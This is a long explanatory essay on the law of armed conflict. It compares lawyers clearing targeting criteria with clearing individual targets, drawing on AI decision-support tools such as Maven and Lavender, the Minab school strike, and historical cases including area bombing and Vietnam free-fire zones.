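# Legal approval of targeting criteria instead of individual targets

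## What it means to approve criteria instead of targets

Before an attack, armed forces that follow the law of armed conflict must satisfy themselves that the person or object they mean to strike is a lawful target. Military lawyers advising on that decision can review each proposed target, or they can approve a rule for picking out targets that other people, and increasingly software, then apply repeatedly.

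Suppose a military plans an air strike on a house that an armed group, group X, uses as a headquarters. When a lawyer reviews the individual target, the lawyer gets a file on the house with satellite images, a summary of intercepted calls, an estimate of who lives there and next door, and the planned weapon. The lawyer asks whether the evidence shows a headquarters, how old it is and how many civilians the bomb would probably kill, and then advises the commander. When the lawyer reviews only criteria, the lawyer has never heard of the house. Months earlier, the lawyer advised that "command posts of group X" are lawful targets. An intelligence analyst now decides from the images and calls that the house is one of these command posts and passes it on for attack.

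Target-level approval is legal clearance of one named person or one located object. Criteria-level approval is legal clearance of a rule for picking out targets. A lawyer clears the rule once, and others apply it to many cases.

Approving criteria instead of individual targets is not unusual. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) contrasts a judgement about one bridge or one person with a collective judgement, such as a decision that all active members of an armed group are lawful targets unless they are out of the fight. In US practice, once the competent authority has "declared hostile" a group, soldiers may use deadly force against its members as soon as they positively identify them, and are not expected to have a lawyer with them. Approving criteria gets harder to defend as the gap widens between the criteria the lawyer approved and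 the evidence available to whoever applies them.

### The law that the approval has to satisfy

Most of the relevant rules are written in Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty on wars between states. The United States is not a party, but much of the treaty's content binds states as customary law. Wolf thinks this is likely true of the rule on verifying targets, both in wars between states and in wars against armed groups.

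The legal analysis starts with the principle of distinction in Article 48, which requires the parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The house in the example is a military objective only because of its use. If group X moves out on Tuesday, a bomb on Wednesday probably hits a civilian house, even if the lawyer approved command posts as targets in the spring.

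An enemy may attack members of the armed forces, other than medical and religious personnel, because they are members, until they surrender, fall into enemy hands or are too badly hurt to fight. Civilians lose their protection only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", which lawyers call direct participation in hostilities. A civilian firing a mortar, for example, is a lawful target while he does it. Fighters in armed groups don't fit easily into either category, and lawyers disagree over whether belonging to such a group is enough to make someone a lawful target or whether the person must have a fighting role.

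Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether a home, school, place of worship or other normally civilian object is contributing to military action must presume that it is not. The analyst looking at the house therefore starts from a presumption against attack.

Article 57 turns these rules into steps. Under the verification duty, those who "plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. They must also choose weapons and methods so as to limit civilian harm, and call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practicable, considering both humanitarian and military factors, so a commander may take account of the time and staff a check would require. The proportionality rule prohibits an attack if the expected civilian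 harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The target must be verified before anyone can properly weigh harm against advantage, as Sari (2026) points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, because the proportionality rule concerns attacks on military objectives.

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level". According to *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, a factsheet from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), many states already employed such lawyers because the law had grown more complex, and the Protocol made it an obligation. The ICRC finds the same duty in customary law, and the United States does not object to this article, though it objects to much of the Protocol. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Advisers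 in the Field during Armed Conflict* (2021) interprets Article 82 to mean that advisers belong with commanders in the field, a reading drawn from an article by the jurist Yoram Dinstein.

Article 82 gives the lawyer an advisory role and leaves the decision to the commander. It does not entitle a lawyer to see every target or to veto one, so a force that asks its lawyers only about categories does not obviously breach it. Any legal problem with criteria-level approval would arise under Article 57.

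### What a criterion can be made of

The simplest criteria specify a status, such as "members of the armed forces of state Y". That status is also the legal ground for attack, although a soldier still has to recognise a member, usually by the uniform. Wolf calls a trait like the uniform a proxy feature, meaning that attackers take it as evidence that someone is a lawful target, though it doesn't make them one.

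Other criteria describe a function or conduct, such as "anyone moving munitions for group X". For civilians, these criteria follow the rule on direct participation in hostilities, which removes protection only while a person is participating, so someone who met the criterion last week may not meet it today. Criteria for objects use categories such as command posts, ammunition stores and radar sites. A radar site is military by nature, so identifying it as one nearly settles whether it is a military objective. A command post is harder to classify because it may be a flat with a telephone.

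A behavioural signature is further removed from the legal ground for an attack. The rule describes a pattern that observers can see from a distance, such as a group of armed men driving at night towards a front line, and it applies to people whose names are unknown. Driving at night is lawful, and so is carrying a gun in many places. The rule consists entirely of proxy features, and its value depends on how often the pattern means what the attackers think it means.

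When the rule is a score threshold, software rates each person or building on how closely it resembles known targets and proposes those above the threshold as targets. A lawyer who approves such a rule also approves its error rate, perhaps without having seen it.

A zone defines targets by place, such as everything inside a line on the map or every vessel in a stretch of sea. An area of land can be a military objective because of its location. But a civilian who walks into it is still a civilian, so presence in the zone is at best evidence of a person's status.

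Unlike criteria that identify targets, a preset casualty number sets how many civilian deaths planners may expect from a strike before they must seek senior approval. The proportionality test weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, but the number covers only the harm, since it is the same whether the strike would kill a general or a driver.

Forces can combine criteria. A rule might allow strikes on any member of group X who scores above a threshold and is inside a given district, provided the expected deaths stay under a set limit. Lawyers could approve each criterion separately without any lawyer reviewing the resulting strike.

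### Where the lawyer stands

Wolf's model divides the process between the legal rule and the strike into stages. He wrote it for AI decision-support systems, software that proposes targets or courses of action to a human who then decides, but most of the stages also exist when people do all the work. Legal qualification is the decision that a class of persons or objects may lawfully be attacked. The next stages are choosing a method for sorting people or objects into that class and choosing the features to sort by. Classification is the decision that a particular person or object belongs to the class, after which someone has to identify and locate it. Here is the model applied to the house, with a lawyer who cleared only "command posts of group X".

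| Stage | The question for the house | The lawyer's part |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | Are command posts of group X lawful targets? | Answers it |
| Choice of method | Do analysts sort the buildings, or does software propose them? | None, unless the approval also covers the method |
| Choice of features | What is the sign of a command post: guards, aerials, visits by known commanders? | None here; some if the criterion is a signature or a score |
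| Classification | Is this building a command post? | None |
| Identification and location | Is the building in the pilot's sights the one the analyst meant? | None |

The last two stages often happen at once, as when a soldier meets an enemy in uniform and classifies and locates him at a glance. They happen separately when software flags someone from phone records days before anyone knows where he is. Mistakes at the last stage can also involve buildings. In the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Wolf cites this as a case of mistaken identity, because nobody had judged the embassy to be a military objective and the planners took it for a different building.

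A mistake about whether a category of people or objects is a lawful target affects every strike made under the rule. Careful analysts make it worse because they find more of the wrong people. A lawyer reviewing the criteria is well placed to prevent this. Mistakes in classifying particular people or buildings are scattered across individual cases. In a hypothetical example, analysts label 500 buildings as command posts and are right 90% of the time. Fifty of the buildings are not command posts, even though the legal advice that command posts are lawful targets was correct.

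The table omits proportionality because Wolf's model concerns verification. The proportionality assessment comes later and requires a located target, a weapon, a time of day and some idea of who is nearby. A lawyer who approved only the category takes no part in that assessment either, unless a preset casualty limit stands in for the lawyer's advice.

Software can further reduce human scrutiny at the lower stages. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) argues from reported Israeli practice that such tools now help identify, select and nominate targets, and may displace human judgement in those steps. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) warns that the human may become a "passive approver" of the system's recommendations. If that happens when a lawyer has approved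 only the criteria, the lawyer is relying on an analyst to check each target, and the analyst is relying on the software to do it.

Outsiders often cannot tell which arrangement a force uses. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, citing unnamed sources, reported that an Israeli system called Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed groups Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that operators checked only that each target was male. Wolf uses the report as an illustration without endorsing its accuracy. Israel has answered that its forces verify targets in the wider targeting process just as they would without the software. A 2026 account in JUSTICE, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, which is favourable to the Israeli military, says the software is used at the intelligence-gathering stage and that legal advisers review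 both the facts and the law afterwards. It also describes a "Target Room" where lawyers, engineers and senior intelligence officers go over suggested targets before a commander decides. If every strike went this way, Israeli forces approved individual targets, with software used at an earlier stage. +972's sources instead describe approval of criteria, with almost no checks afterwards.

### Weapons reviews and rules of engagement

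Approval of criteria is easy to confuse with the weapons review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare, it must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. An ordinary rifle would pass, but the review does not determine whom a soldier may shoot with it. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* argues that two reported Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, which suggests targets to intelligence analysts, could both in principle pass an Article 36 review, and that the problem is how the military used them. The paper accepts the press reports more readily than Wolf does. Approving a threshold for Lavender would be a separate legal act, and passing a weapons review could not replace it.

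Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when and against whom it may use force. They can be stricter than the law, for reasons of policy or alliance politics, but they cannot make an unlawful attack lawful, so a pilot who follows them may still carry out an unlawful attack. They can overlap with targeting criteria, because a phrase that a lawyer has cleared may reappear in the rules as a permission. A declaration that a group is hostile works in roughly this way. Under NATO doctrine, Sari notes, staff validating a target still ask separately whether it is a lawful military objective and whether attacking it would comply with the rules of engagement.

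### Whether a cleared rule is enough

The law wants each attack verified and weighed. Can a force meet that demand when its lawyers approve only the criteria?

One view is that a lawyer's approval of the criteria can be enough, provided the criteria are sound and the people who apply them are competent and have time. The duties in Article 57 fall on those who plan or decide upon an attack, and the article does not mention lawyers. Article 82 requires legal advice only when necessary. Targets must be verified only as far as is feasible, and in a large war it may not be feasible for a lawyer to review every file. An analyst who has studied group X for years may also know better than any lawyer what its command posts look like. On this view, the lawyer's absence from the lower stages is an ordinary division of labour.

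The other answer is that a rule can settle only legal qualification. Each time, someone must still decide as a legal question whether this house is a command post tonight and whether the advantage justifies the harm to the family upstairs. Sari, writing about autonomous weapons, supports part of this. He argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object and continues until someone or something has identified it. On his account, the ICRC, by contrast, would have the operator complete verification before launching the weapon. But Sari does not require a lawyer for each target, and he thinks machines can do some of the verification. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* (2026), written for the campaign group Article 36, Guyot and Moyes go much further. They want states to stop basing target recommendations on AI until new rules prevent such systems from being the primary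 basis for life-and-death decisions.

Much of the disagreement is about what kind of judgement a person makes when applying the rule. Judging that a man is wearing the enemy's uniform is close to plain observation, and a lawyer would add little to it. Judging that he behaves like a member of group X also involves deciding how much evidence is enough to kill someone, and the lawyer who approved that criterion may never have addressed that question.

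## How armed forces clear targets and target types in advance

Armed forces approve both individual targets and targeting criteria, often in the same operation. Their targeting manuals set out steps for turning a commander's general aims into a list of located targets, and lawyers advise at several of these steps. The US manual is Joint Publication 3-60, *Joint Targeting*. NATO's manual, Allied Joint Publication 3.9, follows nearly the same steps.

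### From a commander's aims to a target list

Both manuals describe a cycle of six phases. The commander sets objectives and guidance. Staff then develop targets, work out which weapons would have the intended effect on them, and present the results to the commander, who decides and assigns forces. Units plan and carry out the missions, and analysts assess what the strikes achieved. Their assessment informs the next cycle.

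The first legal approval comes in the first phase and covers targeting criteria. Lawyers advise on the rules of engagement and on the kinds of target the campaign may attack. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, where the member governments sit, approves sets of targets such as air defences without seeing the individual targets. Commanders then choose targets within those sets.

Target-level work begins with target development, in which analysts open a file on a potential target. For the house that group X uses as a headquarters, the file records where the house is, what it does for the group and what surrounds it. US records also use a code for each facility's function, such as "command post". The file must then pass two checks. In vetting, intelligence staff check whether the evidence is accurate. In validation, staff check whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether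 attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

Validation is the main stage at which a lawyer can read a single file and object to it. The legal test leaves much to judgement. Schmitt (2024), in *Conflict in Gregoria and Tanaka*, drew on a workshop that included military lawyers from the United States, Israel, the Netherlands and Britain. He writes that an attacker does not need absolute certainty about a target and that there is no fixed threshold. The object also does not need a direct link to the fighting, as long as it makes an "actual and discernible" contribution to military activity.

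Staff keep several lists, and the list on which a place appears determines what forces may do to it.

| List | What it holds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| No-strike list | Hospitals, schools, places of worship and other protected places | Forces may not attack them unless they lose their protection |
| Joint target list | Validated targets without special limits | Staff may nominate them for attack |
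| Restricted target list | Valid targets with limits, such as "only at night" or "spare the power station next door" | Forces may attack only within the limits |
| Prioritised target list | Nominated targets in order of importance | The commander assigns aircraft and missiles to them |

The no-strike list works only for places that somebody has recognised and entered.

A lawyer can advise again once planners have chosen a weapon and an aim point, which make it possible to assess proportionality. However, a preset casualty threshold may determine whether the question goes to a senior commander. The last review before execution usually takes place at a targeting board, where staff from different branches, including a legal adviser, agree on a prioritised list for the commander to approve.

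### Planned strikes and strikes of opportunity

The house went through deliberate targeting, in which staff plan the attack in advance and there is a file on the target. Dynamic targeting is used for targets that staff did not expect or found too late to include in the plan. US doctrine divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers call this sequence the kill chain, though journalists now use the phrase for the whole targeting process.

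A pilot might patrol a stretch of desert with standing permission to attack group X's rocket launchers. A lawyer has approved the category "rocket launchers of group X". The pilot, perhaps with an officer watching the same video in an operations centre, decides that the lorry below is one of these launchers. A duty lawyer may also be in the operations centre, and US doctrine calls for legal advice to be available while a mission is carried out. Whether the lawyer advises on this lorry depends on how long it is likely to stay there and whether the orders require legal advice.

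Deliberate targets get more legal attention than dynamic ones, which get little or none. But the file on a deliberate target may have taken months or years to compile and describes the target as it was, while someone is watching a dynamic target when the attack is decided. A good system would combine the two methods by checking a deliberate target again shortly before the attack. The duty in Article 57 to call off a mistaken attack supports this second check.

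How much anyone can learn about a target late in an attack depends on the weapon. A pilot with a camera may notice children in a courtyard, while a Tomahawk cruise missile flies to coordinates that planners loaded before launch. Later versions of the Tomahawk can be given a new target in flight, but that helps only if someone on the staff has seen a reason to change it.

### Who may engage, and whom

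Target engagement authority is the power to approve a strike. A theatre commander who holds this authority can keep it or delegate it to a general, a brigade commander or a patrol leader, often with conditions on the type of target and the expected civilian harm. By delegating, the commander approves criteria instead of individual targets. For example, a commander who allows subordinates to strike artillery in open country has approved all such targets in advance and learns of each strike afterwards.

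The US standing rules of engagement ordinarily allow a soldier to fire only in self-defence, at someone who commits a hostile act or shows hostile intent. Declaring a force hostile removes that condition for its members, so a single declaration can settle whether many thousands of people legally qualify as targets.

The soldier still has to identify the person in front of him. For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US land command issued a card that declared enemy military and paramilitary forces hostile but required positive identification before any engagement, meaning "a reasonable certainty" that the proposed target was a legitimate military target. Soldiers who lacked that certainty were to ask the next commander up. The card also prohibited firing on people who had surrendered or were out of the battle because of sickness or wounds.

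In a dynamic strike, the soldier still has to recognise the target, make sure it has not surrendered, and look for civilians nearby. These are classification and proportionality judgements, and the soldier makes them without a lawyer. That seems adequate against a uniformed army in open country. Against an armed group whose members dress like their neighbours, much more depends on how a patrol interprets "reasonable certainty", and the lawyer who cleared the declaration has no say in that.

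Armed forces shorten the checks further when their own troops are in danger. Schmitt, citing Britain's manual, notes that some parties to Additional Protocol I do not let the presumption of civilian status override a commander's duty to protect troops. The next case arose from a rule meant to protect troops.

### The Tornado that met the criteria

On the night of 22 to 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004.

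The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system detected the Tornado descending towards its base. The system displayed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, heading straight for the battery. It sent the electronic query used to identify friendly aircraft and got no reply, which the board thought was probably due to a power failure in the Tornado's transponder. The track met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew fired in self-defence about a minute after first detecting it.

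The board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement in force, and it put much of the blame on the rules. The classification criteria in the Patriot's computer were very broad because they covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available around the world, and an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. It also criticised the rules of engagement for not being robust enough to stop a friendly aircraft from being taken for a missile, and the training for concentrating on generic threats instead of false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, which left the crew with a poor picture of the surrounding airspace. A US Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that the system's operation was largely automatic and that operators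 had learned to trust its software.

In Wolf's model, the legal qualification was sound, because an incoming missile is clearly a lawful target. The fault was in the features chosen to identify one. Engineers and officers had chosen them long before, without a particular war in mind, and the crew had a minute to question them. The dead were allied airmen, so the rules that protect civilians were not at issue, but the mechanism would work the same way on a civilian target type. A more careful crew would not have helped much unless it had been trained to distrust the display.

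### Maven, from Somalia to Iran

Project Maven started as a Pentagon effort to develop software that detects objects and people in drone video. Google worked on it until employee protests led the company to withdraw in 2018, and the data company Palantir took over. Palantir's Maven Smart System now combines many sources of intelligence on one screen and helps military staff turn detections into proposed strikes.

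*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 18 November 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, covers Maven's early years. It relies partly on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which reports that the software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. The analysis describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers driving home. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

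Airwars found that civilian harm in Somalia increased after Maven's introduction, and it found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. This finding concerns the introduction of AI, and does not compare strikes in which lawyers cleared each target with strikes in which they cleared a target type. It is also limited as evidence about AI, because the number of strikes that Maven assisted is still classified and any comparison of strikes before and after December 2017 also reflects other changes, including President Trump's decision earlier that year to loosen the strike rules for part of Somalia.

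By the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026, Maven was doing much more. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action, including the angle of attack and the munitions. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report by Lyngaas, cites several sources who said that tools such as Anthropic's Claude had sifted data to flag potential targets for commanders. Responding to such reports, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee, "We follow the law and humans make decisions."

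Saying that humans make the decisions leaves open whether they approve each target or a type of target for repeated attack. General Michael Kurilla, who ran US Central Command (Centcom) until 2025, said that its system could strike more than a thousand dynamic targets every 24 hours. If a lawyer spent ten minutes on each of a thousand targets, the reviews would take about 167 hours a day, or seven lawyers on duty at all times. A large headquarters could staff that. The harder problem is how much a lawyer can learn in ten minutes about a target that another person, or some software, has already described as military.

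The Pentagon approved a revised edition of its targeting doctrine, Joint Publication 3-60, in April 2026 without announcing it, and has not put it online. The newest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the revised text, and The Straits Times carries its account in *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisages moving from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The document also warns against over-reliance on AI output and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war and the rules of engagement. In June the Pentagon announced new AI tools for commanders and said that they would not select or strike targets autonomously.

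The chapter describes a possible future, so it is weak evidence of current practice. If forces did work that way, lawyers would mostly have to clear criteria, because the software could act before anyone showed them a particular target.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian officials have put the toll above 175. The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard (IRGC).

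US officials have confirmed very little on the record. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told senators on 14 May that his command had one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, Medill reported. Five days later he told another committee that his staff had checked 39 reported incidents and that only the strike on the girls' school "correlated" with a US strike. He also described the site as an active IRGC base, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site*. This testimony links a US strike to the school but does not explain why the missiles went there. In October, unnamed sources said senior Pentagon officials meant to hold back the investigation report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.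 A Pentagon official replied that the investigation was continuing and there were no updates. No release had been reported by early December 2026.

Unnamed officials have said much more, and their accounts mostly agree about the data. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) report for Reuters that an initial internal inquiry found US forces likely responsible, which the Pentagon has not acknowledged. Human Rights Watch cites a New York Times report that Centcom officers set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Just Security notes that the military label dated from when the building was part of the base, and satellite images show that a fence separated the two between 2013 and 2016.

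According to the Los Angeles Times, one analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was still recorded as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it went into Maven with other candidates, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the order for such a large opening assault left less time to finalise them. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. This does not fit easily with a commercial image from 2018 that already shows painted walls and a football pitch.

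The allegations about AI are less settled. Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people, and in May Lyngaas wrote that it was still unclear whether AI played any role in the error. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* rightly notes that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding by itself to attack a school. The same wrong entry in a paper file could have led to the same strike. The software may still have mattered, because it cut list-making from hours to minutes and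 so left less time for someone to recheck the target.

Formally, Minab was a deliberate target with its own file and a review in several stages, but the review seems to have depended on a category that somebody had assigned years earlier. The US position, which Schmitt quotes, is that decision-makers must presume an object is protected unless the available information indicates that it is a military objective. A database entry reading "Revolutionary Guard facility" is such information, so a lawyer who read the file and trusted the entry could have cleared the strike in good faith. In that case, target-level approval would have added almost nothing to a general clearance of Revolutionary Guard bases.

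A review by one of the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams might have drawn on information outside the file. These teams map civilian life around proposed targets, and their reviews had become routine, though not compulsory. The officials told Bloomberg that Hegseth's cuts had reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one and that no team member looked at Minab. They could not say whether a review would have caught the error.

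Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact. That fits the account of an outdated label, since the missiles would have gone where planners sent them. The mission also found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The mission's report is not legally binding. The White House attacked the Council's record, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility.

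It is hard to know whether other strikes relied on similar labels. At a congressional hearing that month, the Carnegie Endowment scholar Steve Feldstein asked how far the Pentagon was "verifying the target accuracy of all these 1000s of strikes", Military Times reported. The Pentagon's inspector general had reported in May that the department had lost or reassigned civilian-harm staff and stopped funding the platform that managed its civilian-harm data.

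## Area bombing, free-fire zones and blacklists

Armed forces approved targets by criteria long before they had software to apply them. In the Second World War the Royal Air Force (RAF) attacked whole towns. In Vietnam, US and South Vietnamese forces marked out areas where they often assumed that anyone present was an enemy. Under the Phoenix programme they also kept lists of suspected Communist officials to arrest or kill. The law has treated these three criteria differently.

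### Towns as targets

Britain entered the war with a stricter policy. In June 1938 the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, told Parliament that bombing civilians as such was against international law. He added that airmen had to aim at military objectives they could identify and take reasonable care not to hit civilians nearby.

The RAF struggled to hit individual targets. German fighters inflicted too many losses on daylight raids, and at night crews rarely found a particular factory. In August 1941 a civil servant, D. M. Butt, compared crews' reports with photographs taken during the raids. Of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target, only about one in three had come within five miles of it. According to *Area bombing*, a page on the WW2History site, this led to the conclusion that big cities were the only targets average crews could reliably find at night.

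On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry sent Bomber Command a directive that made its main aim "the morale of the enemy civil population and in particular of the industrial workers". Instructions issued the next day made clear that crews were to attack built-up areas, according to World War Two Daily's *Saturday 14 February 1942* (2019). The directive also authorised the command to use its forces "without restriction", which lifted an order from the previous autumn to conserve aircraft and crews, rather than any legal limit. The policy was not entirely new. The historian Tami Biddle, interviewed by Laurence Rees in *Morality of British area bombing*, says the British first bombed a city as a city at Mannheim in December 1940.

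The Air Ministry supplied a list of towns, and the head of Bomber Command chose among them. Arthur Harris, who took command later in February, wanted an early demonstration and picked Lübeck, which the directive listed as an alternative industrial target. According to a history published by the Government of Canada, he chose it because it was fairly easy to find and poorly defended, and because its old timbered houses on narrow streets would burn. Lübeck also had a port and some industry, but these were not among the reasons for attacking it first. On the night of 28 to 29 March, 234 aircraft bombed the town with roughly equal weights of incendiaries and high explosive.

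After raids, Bomber Command photographed the towns from the air and measured how many built-up acres had been destroyed. These measurements showed how well crews had applied the criterion, but not whether they had hit military objectives, because the criterion did not require them to.

No treaty in force at the time dealt specifically with bombing from the air. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbade bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", but lawyers disagreed about whether a city far behind the front, ringed with anti-aircraft guns, counted as undefended. Jurists had drafted rules in 1923 that would have confined bombing to military objectives, but states never adopted them. Defenders of area bombing could also cite Hugh Trenchard, an early chief of the RAF, who had argued before the war that the morale of enemy workers was a legitimate target.

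British officials' own views weaken that defence. *Area bombing* notes that before the war the government would have considered such an instruction unlawful. Later in 1942 the RAF gave its commands rules for bombing German-occupied countries that required them to attack only military objectives, identify them first, and hold off if an error would endanger a populated area. These rules were close to the modern duty of precaution, but they did not apply to Germany, so the RAF's precautions depended on whose civilians lived near the target.

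Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, adopted in 1977, bans indiscriminate attacks, including area bombardment. Paragraph 5(a) covers any bombardment that treats as a single military objective "a number of clearly separated and distinct military objectives" in a city, town, village or similar concentration of civilians. Suppose a town has a tank factory on its northern edge and a rail yard on its southern edge, with three kilometres of housing between them. An attacker may bomb each site if the expected civilian harm is not excessive, but it may not bomb the whole area containing both, even if it has verified that both sites are military objectives.

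The words "clearly separated" are open to some interpretation. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, the US delegation took them to mean far enough apart for an attacker to strike each objective separately. On that reading, the ban becomes stricter as weapons become more accurate, so a cluster of buildings that counted as one objective in 1977 may count as several now. The ICRC regards the ban as customary law. Today the 1942 directive would also violate the simpler rule in Article 51(2), which forbids making the civilian population itself the object of attack.

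### Free-fire zones in Vietnam

US forces in South Vietnam faced the Viet Cong, Communist-led guerrillas who lived in villages and often dressed like the farmers around them. Some villages sheltered them willingly, some under duress, and others opposed them. Simons, who covered the war for the Associated Press, writes in *Free Fire Zones* that US troops seldom knew for certain which villages were which. The free-fire zone was a way around this problem. Charlie Company's *Free-Fire Zone*, from a veterans' site, defines it as an area cleared of all civilians, where forces assumed that anyone remaining was hostile.

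On paper, the zones came with controls. Outside them, troops needed clearance from South Vietnamese officers for all but clearly defensive fire. Inside, that clearance had already been given for the whole area, with approval from South Vietnamese political authorities. Charlie Company's *The Rules of Engagement* says that all the other rules still applied. The Pentagon gradually added limits to the cards it issued to commanders. Troops could not have a village bombed without warning even if they had taken fire from it, and nobody could declare it a free-fire zone until the civilians were out. Some Americans thought the rules of engagement were far too tight, and Senator Barry Goldwater had them entered in the Congressional Record in protest. The military later renamed the areas "specified strike zones". Simons dates the end of the term "free-fire zone" to the late 1960s.

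The legality of a free-fire zone depends largely on what the advance clearance covered. On a narrow reading, it only let a unit that had found a lawful target fire without asking a higher headquarters, a step otherwise needed because another friendly unit might be in the way. Current US doctrine still uses the term "free-fire area" in this sense, which is lawful because the unit must still find a lawful target. On the wide reading, being in the zone makes a person a target, so the official who approves the zone also classifies people they will never see as targets.

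Soldiers often reasoned in the second way. Lieutenant William Calley, whose orders led to the massacre at My Lai in 1968, defended himself by saying that headquarters staff had told him that "everyone there was a VC or a VC sympathizer". In *Signature Strikes*, a post on Opinio Juris, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller compares this remark with reports that US officials later counted military-age males killed in drone strike zones as combatants. A comment under the post quotes Colin Powell's memoir of his service in Vietnam, which describes how helicopter crews who saw a suspicious-looking man would fire in front of him. If he moved, they took the movement as proof of hostile intent, though a frightened farmer would also move.

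The usual defence of the zones is that the army had warned people and moved them out. A warning that works raises the share of fighters among those who remain, so presence becomes better evidence that someone is a fighter, though it may still be poor evidence. In an invented village of 1,000 people, 50 of them fighters, if nine in ten civilians obey the warning and every fighter stays, 95 civilians and 50 fighters remain, so about two-thirds of the people in the "cleared" zone are civilians. Fighters may also be the first to leave. Kalyvas and Kocher (2007), in *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?*, repeat a Greek villager's account of a German raid that caught the men who had no link to the partisans, while the men who did were sleeping outside the village.

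In Vietnam the warnings often didn't work. Simons describes leaflets dropped on farmers who could not read and hurried evacuations that left large numbers of people behind. He cites a US Army lawyer who called the rules "radically ineffective". Investigations of attacks on villages that soldiers had treated as free-fire zones too often found that the villages had been peaceful, but these findings came after the harm was done.

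Even a perfect warning would not have changed the status of the people who stayed, including civilians too ill to leave. On Simons' account, the wide reading fails in law for two reasons. It allows direct attacks on civilians by presuming that anyone who ignores a warning may be killed, which leaves civilians to prove that they are civilians. It also treats the warning as a substitute for aiming at particular military targets. Additional Protocol I, written after the war, is clearer still. Article 57 requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it, and states that nothing in the article authorises an attack on civilians.

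### The yellow line in Gaza

Similar reports came out of Gaza during the war that began in October 2023. In March 2024 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, citing unnamed officers and soldiers, reported that commanders drew "kill zones" around their positions and that troops had orders to shoot people who entered, mainly adult men, even if they were unarmed. The Israeli military has repeatedly said that it attacks only military targets and does not deliberately fire on civilians. Both accounts could be true of different units, since a written order may set stricter conditions for firing than a commander on the spot does.

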